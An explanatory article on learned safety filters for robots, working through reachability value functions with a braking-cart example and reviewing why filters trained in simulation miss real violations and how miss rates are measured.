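# Learned safety filters for robots: correcting them with rare real failures, and the cost of missed violations

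## What is a learned safety filter, and when does it miss a violation?

A safety filter is the part of a robot's control software that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. The actions come from a nominal policy, the controller that performs the task, such as driving a lap or picking up a bag. When the filter rejects an action, control switches to a backup policy, a controller built only to keep the robot safe. In a learned safety filter, a neural network trained on examples classifies the actions, rather than a formula that an engineer derived by hand.

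At every control step, often many times a second, the robot reads its sensors, the nominal policy proposes an action, and the filter scores it. If the score is good, the robot takes the action unchanged. Otherwise the backup policy controls that step, and the nominal policy proposes again on the next one. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, divides this work into monitoring, which checks whether the proposed action is dangerous, and intervention, which determines what the robot should do instead. Switching outright to the backup policy is the simplest intervention and interferes least often, but it can make a robot jerk back and forth when the nominal policy keeps proposing dangerous actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smoother alternative, in which the filter looks for the safe action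 closest to the one proposed.

A filter of this kind needs no information about the task, so one filter can guard many nominal policies, including manual control with a joystick. It must also be permissive. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves is safe from collisions, but customers may return it.

### Failure and the point of no return

The failure set contains the states that are themselves violations, such as when the car has touched the barrier or the cup lies broken on the floor. A filter that recognised only these states would often act too late, because many failures become inevitable before they happen. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for a robot arm that lifts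 an open bag of Skittles. Once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag, but for a moment nothing wrong is visible on any camera.

The unsafe set contains the failure set and all these doomed states. A filter has to find the edge of this unsafe set. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses "unsafe" only for the failures themselves and calls the doomed states "irrecoverable", such as a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb. Nakamura and colleagues use "unsafe" for both. The wider usage suits a filter better, because a filter that intervenes only once a failure occurs is too late to prevent it.

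### From a margin to a value

The mathematics starts with a margin function, ℓ(s), which scores the state s at a single moment. The score is positive when s lies outside the failure set and negative when it lies inside. For collisions, the score is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle, made negative when the robot overlaps it. Spilled sweets have no such formula, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled observations to score intact scenes as positive and spilled ones as negative. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026), a monitor for robot arms that learned their task from demonstrations, combines three scores: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training scenes, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. "Failure" here means losing the conditions for completing the task, which is broader than a collision.

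The margin concerns only the present. The safety value function V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will meet from s onward if it acts as well as it can. One equation defines it, with s′ standing for the state that follows s after action a:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The value of a state is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the best value reachable in one step. This rule, called the minimum backup, passes the value of a future violation back to earlier states. ("Backup" here means a value update and is unrelated to the backup policy.) If the robot collides at step 50, the negative margin there becomes the value at step 49, unless some action at step 49 avoids the collision. If none does, the negative value passes to step 48, and so on, until it reaches a state with an escape. The earliest state without an escape marks the edge of the unsafe set.

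A filter has to judge actions as well as states, and for that it uses the safety Q-function:

Q(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) }

Q(s, a) is the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The value V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) among the available actions. Once Q has been trained, the filter can use it to score a proposed action directly, without a model that predicts the next state. Q also supplies a backup policy, which is to take the action with the highest Q. Using one function for both the check and the backup policy is simpler, but an error in Q can corrupt both at once.

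### A cart and a wall

A cart rolls at speed v toward a wall d metres away, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most a. Under full braking, it stops in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. The cart is safe if d is at least that distance. At 2 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², it takes 0.4 seconds and 0.40 m to stop.

The margin is the distance d, counted as negative if the braking path would run past the face of the wall. The lowest margin under full braking is then V = d − v²/(2a). If the filter checks ten times a second and the nominal policy proposes to coast, the cart covers 0.20 m before the next check, so the Q-function's value for coasting is V at a point 0.20 m closer to the wall.

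| Distance to wall | Margin now | Value V | Q for coasting 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | +0.70 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 m | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 m | +0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.30 m | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

All four margins are positive because the cart has not touched anything. At 0.30 m, however, the cart is 10 cm short of the distance it needs to stop, so it will hit the wall at 1 m/s even with the brakes fully on. At 0.50 m the cart can still stop in time, but coasting is unsafe because it would bring the cart to 0.30 m in a tenth of a second. A correct filter therefore blocks coasting at any distance under 0.60 m, even though the state is safe down to 0.40 m.

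Doubling the speed to 4 m/s quadruples the stopping distance to 1.60 m. Wang and colleagues show the same effect for a simulated car on a race track, where the region of safe positions shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises. Real filters also use the quantity from the cart example. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) includes a filter that monitors how much room would be left if the robot started braking now, and blends in a braking command when that room falls below a threshold.

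The cart doesn't need a neural network. For a more complicated robot, the exact value usually comes from a grid over all its possible states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Nakamura and colleagues' filter for a simple simulated car, which works from camera images, takes in a compressed description of 544 numbers. At that size, a trained approximation is the only realistic option, and it lacks the guarantee an exact solution would provide.

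### Why the minimum, and not a sum

Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training such networks, normally adds up rewards over time, so good steps can offset bad ones. Suppose one robot moves through a gap with a margin of 0.05 m for ten steps, and another has 1 m of clearance for nine steps and then cuts 0.2 m into an obstacle. Their margins sum to 0.5 and 8.8, so the robot that crashed scores far better. Scoring each robot by its smallest margin instead gives +0.05 and −0.2, which correctly ranks the robot that didn't crash higher.

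A large penalty for failure doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because standard reinforcement learning discounts the future. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. With γ at 0.95, a penalty of 100 that lies a hundred steps away counts for about 0.6 today, so the rewards from a few steps can outweigh it. Sue and colleagues identify this as the reason a fixed penalty blurs the line between safe states and states from which failure is unavoidable. They still sum rewards, but increase the penalty as the episode goes on so that it always outweighs the rewards the robot collected before the failure. This method can work, but it requires a specially designed reward and a cap on episode length to stop the penalty from growing without bound.

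Some earlier filters used a yes-or-no signal, 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Hsu and colleagues note that a network trained this way learns slowly, because it gets information only from actual failures. With a continuous margin, the network also learns from near misses, such as a cart that stops 2 cm short of a collision.

### The discounted form

The minimum backup also has a defect, because a learning algorithm that tries to solve it by repeated updates can get stuck at a wrong value. Consider a cart at rest one metre from the wall. It will stay there, so its value should be 1. But the equation for that state is V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 satisfies. If the network's initial guess is −5, every update returns −5.

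Fisac and colleagues introduced a remedy in 2019, according to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It mixes a little of the present margin into every update:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

For the resting cart, with γ at 0.9, one update raises the guess from −5 to −4.4, and further updates keep raising it toward 1. The discounted update is a contraction, meaning each update brings any two guesses closer together, so all guesses converge to a single answer. Wang and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. As γ approaches 1, the answer approaches the undiscounted value.

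In practice, one network learns to estimate Q while another learns to propose backup actions that score well under that estimate. A simulator supplies transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state, and training moves the estimate of Q toward the right-hand side of the discounted equation. For their race-track car, Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.9995, giving an expected episode of 2,000 steps, and started many simulated runs near the track's edge, where safety is hardest to judge. Training took under an hour on a graphics processor.

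Keeping γ that close to 1 matters because discounting can alter the geometry of the value function, as Wang and colleagues warn. At 0.35 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, the cart is 5 cm too close to stop, so its undiscounted value is −0.05. With ten checks a second and γ at 0.99, the discounted value is about −0.04, still negative. With γ at 0.9 it is +0.02, and a filter using that value would classify a certain crash as safe. The value rises because each update mixes in some of the present margin, which is still comfortably positive. This mixing can raise the value but never lower it. A filter can therefore miss a violation because of the equation it solves, even with a perfect simulator and a perfectly trained network.

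*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discusses several other discounted forms, which behave differently. Ahmed and Begum place the discount inside the minimum, as min{ℓ, γQ}, so the value of a distant failure shrinks toward zero but stays negative.

### Whose failure does Q predict?

Everything so far assumed that the robot would act as well as possible from the next step on. Training can instead assume that it will follow one particular policy, π:

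Qπ(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s), Qπ(s′, π(s′)) }

The policy-specific Qπ differs from the best-case Q only in using the policy's own next action instead of the best one, but this changes what "unsafe" means. The best-case Q is negative when nothing the robot could do would prevent failure, while Qπ is negative whenever this policy will fail, even if another policy would have avoided failure.

Suppose the cart's nominal policy brakes gently, at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. At 0.70 m, the best-case value is +0.30 and the value under the gentle policy is −0.30, and both are correct. If an engineer lets the gentle policy run, records the crash and labels the state at 0.70 m as unsafe, a best-case filter that accepted this state will appear to have missed a violation, although it could have waited another few centimetres, braked hard and prevented the crash.

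The opposite confusion is more dangerous. A positive best-case value means that some rescue exists, but the robot has only the backup policy it was given. If that policy brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 0.50 m to stop. At 0.45 m the best-case value is +0.05, so the filter is correct by the best-case definition to accept the state, but the backup policy then takes over and hits the wall. The robot's protection depends on the value under its actual backup policy. Wang and colleagues describe a family of methods that learn this value by fixing a backup controller, running it from many starting points, and training the network on the lowest margins that result. The value under any fixed policy can never exceed the best-case value, so these methods give up some usable states in return for a value that the robot's own backup policy can achieve.

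Published work sometimes mixes the two meanings. Ahmed and Begum state in an appendix that their Q-function evaluates one fixed policy and doesn't search for better actions. But in their main text, they explain a positive score as a sign that a safe sequence of actions exists, which is the best-case meaning. Nakamura and colleagues take the maximum over actions throughout. Miss rates from the two papers would count different events, so comparing them would tell a reader little about which filter is better.

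### The four outcomes

Once "unsafe" is defined, every filter decision falls into one of four classes. By convention, "unsafe" is the positive class, as illness is in a medical test, so a false negative is an unsafe action that the filter accepts. The table uses the coasting cart again, with full braking as the backup policy and invented estimates from an imperfect network. The filter rejects an action when the estimate is below zero, though a designer may choose a stricter threshold.

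| | Filter refuses | Filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe action** (coasting at 0.50 m, true Q −0.10) | True positive. Estimate −0.08: the cart brakes and stops 0.10 m short. | False negative, or miss. Estimate +0.05: the cart coasts to 0.30 m and can no longer stop. |
| **Safe action** (coasting at 0.70 m, true Q +0.10) | False positive, or false alarm. Estimate −0.02: the cart brakes sooner than it had to. | True negative. Estimate +0.12: the cart coasts to 0.50 m and can still stop. |

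Ahmed and Begum call a miss "false safe" and a false alarm "false unsafe", which are harder to mix up. The network is about equally wrong in both cases in the table, with an error of 0.15 m for the miss and 0.12 m for the false alarm. The false alarm only delays the cart for a moment, but the miss leaves it at 0.30 m, where the filter may well refuse every further proposal. Those refusals would be correct, but too late to prevent the violation.

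A safety function can misjudge which states are failures, or what will happen from states that are not yet failures. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these errors in its classification of candidate functions. Some candidates accept states that are already failures. Others reject every failure but accept states that the robot cannot stop from getting worse. For example, if a designer used only the cart's distance to the wall as its value function, the distance would be correct at every moment but the cart would still crash.

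A network needs examples from the unsafe side of the boundary to place it correctly. On a physical robot, each of these examples is a collision, a breakage or a spill, and Ahmed and Begum describe collecting them as dangerous and inefficient. Developers therefore gather most of their failures in simulators, where a crash does no damage, even though the simulated robot does not behave exactly like the real one.

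## Why does a safety function trained in simulation miss real violations?

When a filter trained in simulation accepts an action that fails on the real robot, the miss can come from differences between the simulated robot and the real one, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Other misses would happen even in a perfect simulator. TAIL-Safe helps separate these causes. Ahmed and Begum collected all its failures in simulation, ran it on a real arm without further training, and reported a way the simulation had been wrong.

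### TAIL-Safe, from photographs to the robot

The robot is a Franka arm with a camera on its wrist. Its two tasks are picking one particular sweet out of a cluttered workspace and moving an object into a bowl. For each task, Ahmed and Begum guided the arm by hand through 45 demonstrations and trained a nominal policy to imitate them. The policy failed in at least three runs out of four when they moved the objects by up to 5 cm or turned them by up to 30°.

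To collect failures without breaking anything, they built a digital twin, a virtual copy of the workspace. They took 100 photographs in about five minutes, and Gaussian splatting turned these into a three-dimensional scene in another fifteen. This technique represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint, so the policy receives images close to those from the real camera. A kinematic model of the arm moves through the scene. It tracks joint angles and positions but not forces, such as the friction between a fingertip and a sweet.

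Ahmed and Begum ran the policy in a digital twin about 500 times per task. They shifted and rotated the objects, added random noise, and steered some runs toward the edge of the region where the policy succeeds. About 40% of the runs failed, which gave them about 200 failures per task without risking the arm.

The three scores behind the margin function, h, work as follows:

- Visibility measures how close the object is to the centre of the camera image. A point on the object counts as 1 at the centre, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge, and the score is the average over all its points.
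- Recognisability compares the current image with those from the demonstrations, using the policy's own vision network. The distance between them counts for more in directions where the demonstrations hardly varied.
- Graspability compares the position and angle the gripper would have after the proposed action with the nearest good grasp.

A small network called WeightNet combines them:

h(s, a) = w₁ × visibility + w₂ × recognisability + w₃ × graspability − τ

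The threshold τ is learned, and the weights add up to 1 and change with the state. The weights have to change because the gripper hides the object as it closes, so low visibility is a warning sign during the approach but normal at contact. When Ahmed and Begum fixed the three weights at equal values, the formula classified none of 152 successful runs as safe.

After a run has finished, Ahmed and Begum turn these momentary scores into training labels for the safety Q-function. They label each step with the lowest h from that step to the end. If the scores in a run are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the labels are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Their appendix gives a different method, in which the labels start from the outcome, +1 for success and −1 for failure, and pass backward through y = min{h, γy′}, where y′ is the next step's label and γ is 0.99.

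The two recipes give different labels to a run that scores well throughout and then fails, for instance because the sweet slips out of a well-placed grip. The main text's recipe labels every step of that run safe, while the appendix's recipe labels every step unsafe, with a label of about −0.37 for a step 100 steps before the end. The safety function can learn from a failure that the three scores miss only if it is trained with the appendix's recipe.

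When Q is negative for a proposed action, TAIL-Safe adjusts the action instead of handing control to a separate backup policy. It moves the action a short distance in the direction in which Q rises fastest, a method called gradient ascent:

a ← a + 0.05 × ∇ₐQ / ‖∇ₐQ‖

∇ₐQ is the direction in which changing the action raises Q fastest, and dividing it by its length makes every move the same size. The filter repeats the move until Q reaches zero, or stops after ten attempts. This requires Q to have a slope, but a network trained only on the labels is nearly flat in places. Ahmed and Begum added a training penalty that makes Q slope upward toward actions from successful runs, and they capped how steep Q can be. From 200 unsafe starting states, gradient ascent succeeded 20% of the time with the plain network, 35% with the steepness cap, and 100% with both the cap and the penalty. Reaching a positive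 Q makes the arm safer only if Q is correct.

The trained filter then went onto the real arm unchanged.

| Task and setting | Runs per condition | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy picking, twin | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Pick-and-place, twin | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Candy picking, real arm | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Pick-and-place, real arm | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

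The improvement is far too large to be chance. The stated run counts can't be exactly right for two of the baseline figures, because 25.0% of 50 runs is 12.5 and 23.3% of 200 is 46.6. The perfect scores also don't rule out rare failures, since a system that failed 3% of the time would still complete 100 real runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

In all these runs, the objects stayed within the 5 cm and 30° that the twin had covered. In further trials, the researchers pushed the real arm off course by hand or by remote control. On their project page, Ahmed and Begum report success on every "recoverable" episode of this kind, but they don't say how many episodes there were or how they decided which ones were recoverable.

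### The 8% mismatch

Among the limitations of TAIL-Safe, Ahmed and Begum write that they "observed 8% of grasp failures in reality that the twin predicted as successes". It is unclear what the 8% is a share of, and the number of failures the twin missed depends on the answer. Suppose the arm attempts 200 real grasps, 50 of them fail, and the twin correctly predicted all 150 successes. The twin missed 4 of the 50 failures if the 8% is a share of real failures, but about 13 if it is a share of predicted successes.

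| If the 8% is a share of... | Real failures the twin missed | Twin's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| real grasp failures | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| grasps that the twin predicted to succeed | about 13 of 50 | 26% |
| all real grasps | 16 of 50 | 32% |

The wording best fits reading the 8% as a share of real grasp failures. Ahmed and Begum give no counts, so the figure could come from a single missed failure out of twelve. They also don't say which runs the mismatches occurred in. If 8% of all grasps had failed unexpectedly during the filtered runs, the chance of 100 successes in a row would have been about 1 in 4,000. The mismatches therefore probably come from other runs, unless the arm dropped objects and picked them up again.

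This figure describes the twin, not the filter. The Q-function learned from the twin's outcomes, so it inherits the twin's mistakes, but it might still have refused some of these grasps because one of the three scores was low. The filter's reported miss rate of 0.84% comes from runs in the twin, so it can't include failures the twin doesn't reproduce.

Ahmed and Begum conclude that the safe region may be slightly too large near contact. On the project page they call the twin "physics-faithful", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion and with the paper's description of the twin as kinematic. In the appendix they argue that the twin only needs to look right, because the real robot provides the friction and contact. That is true once the filter is running on the arm, when the twin only redraws the scene from live camera data. But they collected the failures without a real robot, so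 the twin alone determined whether a grasp held.

### Two other ways to train a filter

Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter, LatentSafe, with a world model instead of a simulator. A world model is a network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. Theirs compresses each camera image into a latent, a list of numbers meant to keep what matters, and then predicts the next latent. The safety function trains on these predicted sequences, which researchers call the model's imagination. The world model can learn how a soft bag of sweets behaves without anyone writing down the physics, but it needs real data that includes failures. For the Skittles task, the team recorded 1,300 runs on the real arm: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag safely and 150 in which the bag spilled.

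The test of the filter used a deliberately poor nominal policy, trained on demonstrations in which the bag's opening was sealed, so that bad grasps had no consequences. On open bags, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills lost only a single Skittle each. A good nominal policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter. Some of the remaining spills may not be misses, since a filter can refuse an action in time and the backup policy can still fail to prevent a spill.

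Researchers had trained safety functions in one setting for use in another before either of these systems. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), the usual starting point for this approach, Srinivasan and colleagues pretrained a safety critic (a network that estimates the risk of an action) and then transferred it to new tasks. Nakamura and colleagues compared LatentSafe with a critic of this type on a simulated task, lifting a block from between two others without toppling them. The unfiltered policy toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs, and LatentSafe reduced this to 20%. The safety critic reduced it to 28% at one threshold and 22% at a stricter one, but the stricter threshold also left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

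A filter for a robot hand takes yet another approach. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a 16-joint hand to move an object into requested positions without dropping it. Their filter never accepts or refuses an action outright. It adds a correction δ to every action, and in training it earns this reward for each step on which the hand still holds the object:

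r = 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

A step with no correction has a reward of 1. If the filter shifts each joint command by 0.5 and w is 0.5, the reward drops to 0.89, so a large correction increases the total reward only if it keeps the object in the hand longer. The filter was trained entirely in simulation and moved to the real hand unchanged.

Across 1,200 real goals with a motion-capture system tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4. With only a depth camera on the wrist, it reduced them from 88 to 46. Most of the remaining drops involved a wineglass, for which the filter reduced drops only from 51 to 40. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between simulated and real depth images, and they found that the network's estimates of the glass's position were sometimes badly wrong on the real hand. But they found similar errors for a knife, for which the filter cut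 drops from 22 to 4, so poor vision can explain only part of the wineglass result.

### Optimistic dynamics

A safety function can miss real violations if the simulator overestimates how well the robot brakes. Suppose the cart from the previous section slows at 5 m/s² in simulation but only 4 m/s² in reality. At 2 m/s, the real cart needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.50 m to stop, not 0.40 m, so the filter wrongly treats distances between 0.40 and 0.50 m as safe. At 0.45 m, the filter's value is +0.05, but the true value is −0.05. Even with the brakes fully on, the cart will hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

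The width of the falsely safe band grows with the square of the speed. It is 2.5 cm at 1 m/s, 10 cm at 2 m/s and 40 cm at 4 m/s. A safety allowance tuned at low speed will therefore be too small at high speed.

The filter is designed to intervene as late as possible, so a nominal policy that keeps coasting will bring the cart right up to the boundary and often into the 10 cm band. With ten checks a second, the filter accepts coasting down to 0.60 m, and each accepted step covers 0.20 m. The first refusal therefore comes somewhere between 0.40 and 0.60 m. If every distance in that range is equally likely, half of all approaches end in a crash because the brakes are 20% weaker than expected.

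One common defence is to vary the simulator's physics from run to run. Chuang and colleagues randomised friction, masses and motor properties, and measured one of the hand's motors on a test bench to make the simulated motors respond like the real ones. Randomisation helps less if the network learns the average outcome. Suppose the simulated brakes vary evenly between 4 and 6 m/s², and the network gets no information about which brakes the cart has. The average stopping distance is about 0.41 m, so the network scores 0.45 m as safe, although a cart with the weakest brakes will crash from that distance. Nakamura and colleagues' equation also averages over the world model's possible predictions. They note that a designer could use the worst of several predictions instead, which would make the filter more cautious.

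### Errors in the margin function

The minimum backup passes negative margins back to earlier states. If the margin function fails to recognise a failure, it gives that failure no negative margin to pass back, so the states leading up to it look safe too.

Suppose a classifier learned to recognise collisions from photographs of dented bumpers and detects only impacts faster than 1 m/s. The simulated cart, with its 5 m/s² brakes, hits the wall at 1 m/s or less from any distance between 0.30 and 0.40 m. The classifier scores these collisions as safe, so the edge of the unsafe set moves from 0.40 to 0.30 m. This error is as large as the one from the weak brakes, even though the dynamics were perfect.

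In one run of Nakamura and colleagues' block-lifting simulation, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Their classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks lay flat. If the classifier had been unable to recognise fallen blocks, the safety value would not have given that early warning either.

Misses come mainly from failures that the classifier overlooks every time, while random errors tend to produce false alarms. Spilled sweets stay spilled, so if the classifier randomly overlooks them in one frame, it will probably catch them in the next, and the negative value will still reach the earlier states. A random false detection does more harm because the minimum keeps it. If a classifier wrongly reports failure in 1% of frames, independently, about 63% of safe 100-frame runs will contain at least one false report.

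TAIL-Safe's three scores consistently miss slipping because none of them measures grip. An oily glass can be visible, familiar and well aligned with the gripper, and still slip. The filter can therefore learn about slipping only from a run's outcome, and in the simulated twin that outcome comes from a model without friction.

### Maximisation over actions

A network's estimates are never exact, and choosing the highest favours those that are too high. Suppose the cart has ten possible actions, all truly unsafe with a value of −0.05. The network's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about +0.10 on average, so the state appears safe although none of its actions is. With a hundred such actions, that average rises to about +0.20.

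Overestimates affect a best-case Q-function during training as well as in use, because every update relies on the highest estimate at the next state. An overestimate can therefore spread to earlier states. The minimum backup caps each target at the current margin, which protects the cart when it is nearly touching the wall but gives little protection 0.30 m away, where the margin is still +0.30 and a crash is already certain.

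Ahmed and Begum avoid the problem in training because their labels follow what the nominal policy actually did. The problem can return when the filter intervenes, because gradient ascent searches for a nearby action with a higher Q and may find one whose Q is merely overestimated. A training penalty partly protects against this by lowering Q as actions move away from successful ones. But the penalty applies only at states from successful runs, and recovery matters most in other states.

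Some filters use deliberately pessimistic estimates to counter overestimation. Chuang and colleagues trained one as a baseline, using a safety Q-function that predicts a range of outcomes and scores each action by the worst of them. The filter switched to a backup policy when this Q-function turned negative. In simulation with a rubber duck, the hand dropped it on 9.1% of goals without a filter, 8.2% with this baseline, and 4.5% with their own correction-based filter. Training and testing both took place in simulation, so a sim-to-real gap can't explain the baseline's weak result. However, the experiment didn't isolate overestimation as the cause, and researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method.

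### States outside the training data

A network also gives an answer for situations unlike any it has trained on, and it may wrongly classify a safe situation as unsafe or an unsafe one as safe. In one simulation, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a car on data in which it only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter raised false alarms, refusing states from which the car could escape only by turning right. Training data that lacks a hazard has the opposite effect, causing the filter to miss violations.

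In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, a filter trained only on red Skittles bags failed to prevent real spills with bags of other sweets. The team replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, but failed with bags of plain and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and have a different weight. With the plain M&Ms, it began to intervene but couldn't prevent the spill. The team suggests that the vision network recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the part of the world model that predicts motion still predicted that they would behave like Skittles bags. If so, a new object that looks familiar is more dangerous than one that looks strange, because the filter has no visual sign that the object may behave differently.

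TAIL-Safe has some protection against strange-looking scenes because its recognisability score falls when an image differs from the demonstrations. On the project page, Ahmed and Begum report that Q turned negative in every severe case they tried, including a covered camera and objects far out of place. In their paper, they are more cautious and describe Q's predictions as unreliable once objects move beyond the trained range.

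Ahmed and Begum also rely on smoothness to generalize between training examples. They cap how quickly Q can change and argue that a state-action pair between two safe ones is probably safe too. The cap prevents a small flaw in a rendered image from flipping the filter's decision. But a smooth function can be wrong over a wide area, and an action between two safe ones can be unsafe. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, while the action halfway between drives it into the obstacle.

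### Information that the filter never receives

A robot's sensors don't reveal some violations in time to prevent them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two versions of this problem on a Franka arm. In one, the sensors can't show whether a failure is happening. In the other, they show a failure clearly once it happens but give little warning.

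In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. One filter trained with an ordinary colour camera, and another with an infrared camera as well. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, while the colour-only filter failed to in 17 of 20. Kim and colleagues also measured how much each camera reveals about whether the wax is too hot. The colour image removed about 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared image about 80%. The difference in accuracy was much smaller, 87% against 97%, because a classifier can score well just by predicting the more common answer.

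Most of those 17 failures probably weren't misses. On average, the colour-only filter intervened earlier than the filter with infrared, when the wax was cooler, but its backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded example, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would cause overheating. In tests on recorded sequences, the colour-only model wrongly predicted safety in 1.8% of all cases and the model with infrared in 2.0%. Their false alarm rates differed much more, at 14.9% for the colour-only model and 0.4% for the model with infrared. The lack of infrared information had damaged the backup policy and produced false alarms, but it hardly affected the miss rate.

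Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to predict infrared images as well during training. The filter built on it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't judge the temperature well, and it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with a real infrared camera.

The second experiment did produce misses. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the rule was not to spill. A colour camera shows spilled rice almost perfectly but can't show what is inside the bottle, while a touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication of whether it is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model had predicted a below 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the short action sequences that caused one. The model with touch made that mistake only once.

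Training on more spills wouldn't let a camera see whether an opaque bottle is full. If half of all bottles are full and a given tilt always spills a full one, the best possible prediction from the image is a 50% chance of a spill. A filter can then accept the tilt and miss every spill, or refuse it and raise a false alarm for every empty bottle. The colour-only model often predicted well under 50%, so it may also have had training errors that more data could reduce.

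Kim and colleagues corrected the misses by making the filter stricter. They used conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples so that the error rate stays near a chosen level, here 12%. After calibration, both the filter with touch and the colour-only filter let the arm spill a full bottle in 14% of 50 trials. But when the bottle was empty and safe to tilt, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%.

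A world model can also lose information that the sensors captured. It compresses each image to predict what comes next, and that goal doesn't require it to keep small details that matter for safety. Its latent representations of a safe and a hazardous situation can then be nearly the same, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) found for a world model trained without safety labels. Even good sensors may not be enough for some tasks. Chuang and colleagues saw objects slip out of apparently stable grasps after barely visible changes in finger motion, both in simulation and on the real hand.

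### Which causes could more failures remove?

A real failure is useful when it contains information that the filter lacked and can represent, so some of these causes are much easier to correct than others.

| Cause of misses | Example | Could more real failures remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic dynamics | The real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones | Yes, if the failures cover the speeds and objects the robot will meet |
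| A margin function that overlooks some failures | The classifier scores a gentle collision as safe | Yes, if someone labels these failures correctly. Failures labelled by the same classifier would repeat the error |
| Maximisation over actions | The filter picks an action because its value is overestimated | Partly. A failure corrects the estimate for that action and similar ones, but the next choice may be another overestimated action |
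| States outside the training data | A stiffer bag behaves differently from the familiar one | Only for situations similar to the new failures |
| A latent that drops a relevant detail | Safe and hazardous scenes get nearly the same representation | Only if developers also retrain the network that produces the latent |
| Sensors that don't measure the hazard | A camera can't show whether an opaque bottle is full | No. More failures can make the filter more cautious, but only a better sensor can separate the safe cases from the unsafe ones |

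## How is the false-negative rate measured?

The only way to tell whether new failures have improved a filter is to measure its miss rate before and after. The rate is a simple fraction:

miss rate = misses / (misses + correct refusals)

The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe cases that the filter accepts. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 situations, 20 of them unsafe, and its filter accepts 5 of those 20. The false-negative rate is 25%, although these misses make up only 0.5% of the filter's decisions. A filter that accepted everything would be right in 98% of these situations even though it missed every violation.

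Training for overall accuracy can produce a filter that never predicts a failure. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a robot measures a number between −1 and 1, an unseen disturbance adds another such number, and the robot fails if the sum reaches 1. The robot fails 12.5% of the time, but no measurement makes failure more likely than success. The predictor with the fewest errors therefore never predicts a failure, however much data it trains on. For this reason, Farid and colleagues can train their predictor on a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate instead of its total error.

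### States, actions and whole runs

An evaluator can measure the false-negative rate over states, proposed actions or whole runs. Farid and colleagues use whole runs. A failed run counts as caught if the alarm sounds at any time before the failure, and as missed otherwise. A successful run counts as a false alarm if the alarm sounds even once.

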